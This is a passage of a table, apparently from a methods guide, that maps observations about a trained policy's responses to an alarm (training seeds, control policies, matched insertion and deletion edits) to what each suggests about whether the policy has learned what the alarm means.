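| The response follows the alarm's strength within the training range, but not the chime's | The policy uses the strength of the alarm, and novelty is a less likely explanation |
| The action changes in a specific direction predicted in advance | The policy uses the content of the event, if an arbitrary change was unlikely to match |
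| Most training seeds give the same response | The response is typical of this training procedure, but may still be a novelty response |
| Training seeds give different responses | The training data alone don't determine the response |
| Policies trained where alarms meant nothing respond just as much | The response doesn't require learning what alarms mean |
| Policies trained where alarms mattered respond more, consistently across seeds | Learning what alarms mean probably contributed to the response |
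| Natural episodes with and without the alarm differ, but inserting or deleting only the alarm has no effect | The action follows the alarm, but may depend on the lamp or a shared cause, or on either signal when both are present |
| The alarm passes the matched-edit, direction and control-policy tests, and natural episodes agree | The policy has probably learned to react to the alarm |
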